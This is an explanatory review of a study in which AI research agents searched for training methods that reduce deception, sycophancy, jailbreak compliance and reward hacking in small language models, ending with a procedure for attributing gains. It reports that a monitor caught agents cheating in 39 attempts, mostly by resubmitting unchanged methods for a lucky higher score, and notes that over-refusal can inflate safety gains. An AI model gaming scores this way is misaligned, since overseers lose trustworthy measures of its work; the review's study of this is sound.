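In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to train misbehaviour out of small language models. The ten kinds of misbehaviour included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, saw its scores, shared its results with the others and tried again.

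The agents produced between 44 and 221 methods per target. Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks, and its score on each was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a zero on any benchmark made the whole score zero. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, give 0.43. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

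These figures use the untrained model as the baseline, which is the weakest one available. For a stronger comparison, the team recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the targets and could spend up to eight hours on each. The team implemented every idea as written and trained it with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven targets, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

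The researchers submitted between one and seven ideas per target, while the agents tried about 150. If all the methods were equally good, luck alone would put the best of 150 about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.3 for the best of six. The agents also saw their scores and could adjust a method that failed, but the researchers never saw a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

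The comparison looks different in terms of cost. Five agents working for the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training. A researcher was paid $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours on a single idea. An organisation with a fixed budget could reasonably prefer the agents, but the result doesn't support the stronger claim that the agents have better ideas.

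On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' winning method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and they differed mainly in refinements. Repeated adjustment therefore probably explains much of the agents' lead on this target.

Another experiment in the study did match the number of tries. Using the same targets and models, the team compared 30 new searches that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This is good evidence that a human starting idea adds little when agents will search for hours. The experiment didn't test what the researchers could have achieved with 150 tries and a leaderboard of their own.

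### What held outside the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues hid one extra benchmark per target from the agents. For all ten targets, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. For further tests, they chose the method among the leaders that did best on the hidden benchmark. Its gain carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The cleanest test was Petri, an audit in which another model invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour, because nobody had used Petri scores to select these methods. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every target. For two targets, the team also audited methods ranked lower on the leaderboard.

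| Rank on the agents' benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the audit had appeared by the middle of the leaderboard. Methods higher up scored better on the benchmarks but little better on the audit, as one would expect if the winner's lead were partly due to luck or fitting to the benchmarks. The small models may also have been close to their limit. Four methods on two targets are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and Chen and colleagues leave the question open. The comparison with people used only the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, so auditing the human ideas as well would be informative and take little extra work.

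A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and the team excluded all 39. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

The claim that the methods preserved general ability needs qualifying. The study rejected a method only if its score on a general test fell clearly below the untrained model's, and the tests were so small that a drop of about 11 points could pass. Accuracy at following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

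A method can also produce a gain by making the model refuse more requests. In a separate search on jailbreaks, agents optimised a single benchmark, HarmBench. A check for excessive refusal rejected some of the resulting methods. These had closed 80.1% of the gap on average, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed. Without the check, gains that came largely from refusing harmless requests would have counted as gains from the training methods.

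### Training objective or training data

Each of the agents' methods combined a training objective with a set of examples. To find out which mattered more, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions. The table gives the best score after 150 methods in each search, so that all searches are compared at the same number of tries. *Self-distillation* here means training the model to keep its output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of itself.

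| Objective | Permitted data | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Public datasets only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Any, including the model's own outputs | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuning plus self-distillation | Any, including the model's own outputs | 16.5% |
| Any | Any, including the model's own outputs | 23.3% |

When both searches could use the same data sources, adding self-distillation raised the score from 2.9% to 16.5%, about two thirds of the way to the unrestricted result. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. But the agents could choose different examples from those sources, so training both objectives on one fixed set of examples would be a stricter test.

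Nobody ran self-distillation with public data only, so the table also can't show whether the model's own outputs contributed to the gain. The researchers suggest that these outputs help only with an objective that can exploit them. Measuring such an interaction requires results for all four combinations of objective and data.

The geometric mean also exaggerates the contrast. The best fine-tuning methods closed 37% to 41% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 67.7% for the unrestricted winner, but their overall scores were low because they barely changed the score on another. Each row also comes from a single search. In a related ablation, repeating a search under the same conditions changed the score by more than the differences the team was trying to measure, which were as large as 12 points. The 13.6-point gain from self-distillation is therefore suggestive but uncertain.

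### A procedure for attributing a gain

These cases suggest an order of work for a team that has a new method and wants to know why it scores higher:

1. List everything that differs from the baseline, including the prompt format, the number and source of the examples, the answers drawn per question and the settings tried. A stray space belongs on the list.
2. Match the budgets. Give the baseline the same examples and as many tries, with the same feedback between them. If the method draws nine answers, let the baseline vote over nine.
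3. Change one factor at a time, and run all four cells for any two factors that might depend on each other.
4. Add a random control for the component that gets the credit, such as an untrained probe or random labels. Score the control by the same rules as the method, including any choice made with the test labels.
5. Choose settings and prompts on held-out data, as in the quiver-of-arrows test for probes, and keep a further test that plays no part in any choice.
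6. Repeat every cell with several seeds and report the spread.

The last step determines how small an effect the team can detect. In the example with the new loss and the new prompt, suppose the standard deviation of scores between seeds is 1 point. With *n* seeds per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of √(2/*n*), and the estimated effect of the combination, which uses all four cells, has a standard error of 2/√*n*. Three seeds per cell are more than enough to confirm the 8 points from the prompt. The team needs eight seeds per cell for the 1 point from the loss to reach two standard errors, and 16 for the 1 point from the combination.
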